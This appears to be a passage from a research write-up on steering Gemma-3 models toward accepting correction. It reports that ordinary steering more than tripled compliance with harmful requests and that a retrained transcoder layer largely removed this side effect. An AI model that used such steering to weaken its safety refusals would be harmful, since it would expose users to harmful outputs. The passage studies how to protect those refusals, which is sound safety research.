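Steering the original Gemma models towards accepting correction more than tripled the success rate of harmful requests, but this side effect almost disappeared with the replacement.

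The comparison is somewhat less favourable than it looks, because the replacement had already raised the target preference before any steering. In Gemma-3-12B, steering added about 9 points in the original model but only 6 with the replacement. In Gemma-3-4B, it added 2.6 points in the original model and 1.1 with the replacement. Some of the side effect may have disappeared because steering had a smaller effect overall. The Gemma transcoders also stop feature activations from going below zero, which can make the actual change smaller than the nominal one.

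But weaker steering can't explain most of the improvement. In Gemma-3-12B, safety fell by about 2.7 points for each point of target preference gained by steering the original model, and by 0.3 points with the replacement. In Gemma-3-4B, it fell by about 12 and 3.3 points, respectively.

Yu and colleagues also tested OPIUM, a method that fits the steering vector to preserve refusals without changing the model. With OPIUM, 26.3% of harmful requests still succeeded on the original Gemma-3-12B, so retraining the layer was much more effective than choosing a better direction this way.

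This training requires a moderate amount of labelling. The target behaviour needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the protected set needs only requests, because the original model's predictions serve as the standard. The new datasets contained new harmful requests, so the protection generalised beyond the training examples. However, these datasets did not test a new behaviour, so steering with the replacement could still change the model's politeness, knowledge or political opinions.

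### Evidence about the causes

Supervised transcoder replacement removed most of one large side effect while leaving every layer after the steered one unchanged. The later layers therefore don't make that side effect unavoidable, and it depends on the output they receive from the steered layer. This fits the explanation that ordinary steering directions overlap with directions that matter for other behaviours. It also fits mixing in the dictionary. Training with a loss on the model's output can correct either problem, so the improvement doesn't show which one was present.

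The result also counts against the idea that the model links accepting correction with obeying harmful requests too closely for anyone to separate them. There may still have been a weaker link, since the training changed part of the model and could have weakened it further. Similarly, AlignSAE's features control their concepts partly because the training put the concepts there, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary SAE could have found equally good features.

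The template sentences would allow a stricter test. Researchers could train a replacement layer to steer tense while preserving sentiment, then measure whether steering also changes voice and domain, which were not used in training. If voice and domain also stayed the same, the training would have made steering more selective in general. If only sentiment stayed the same, users would have to list every concept they wanted to protect before training.
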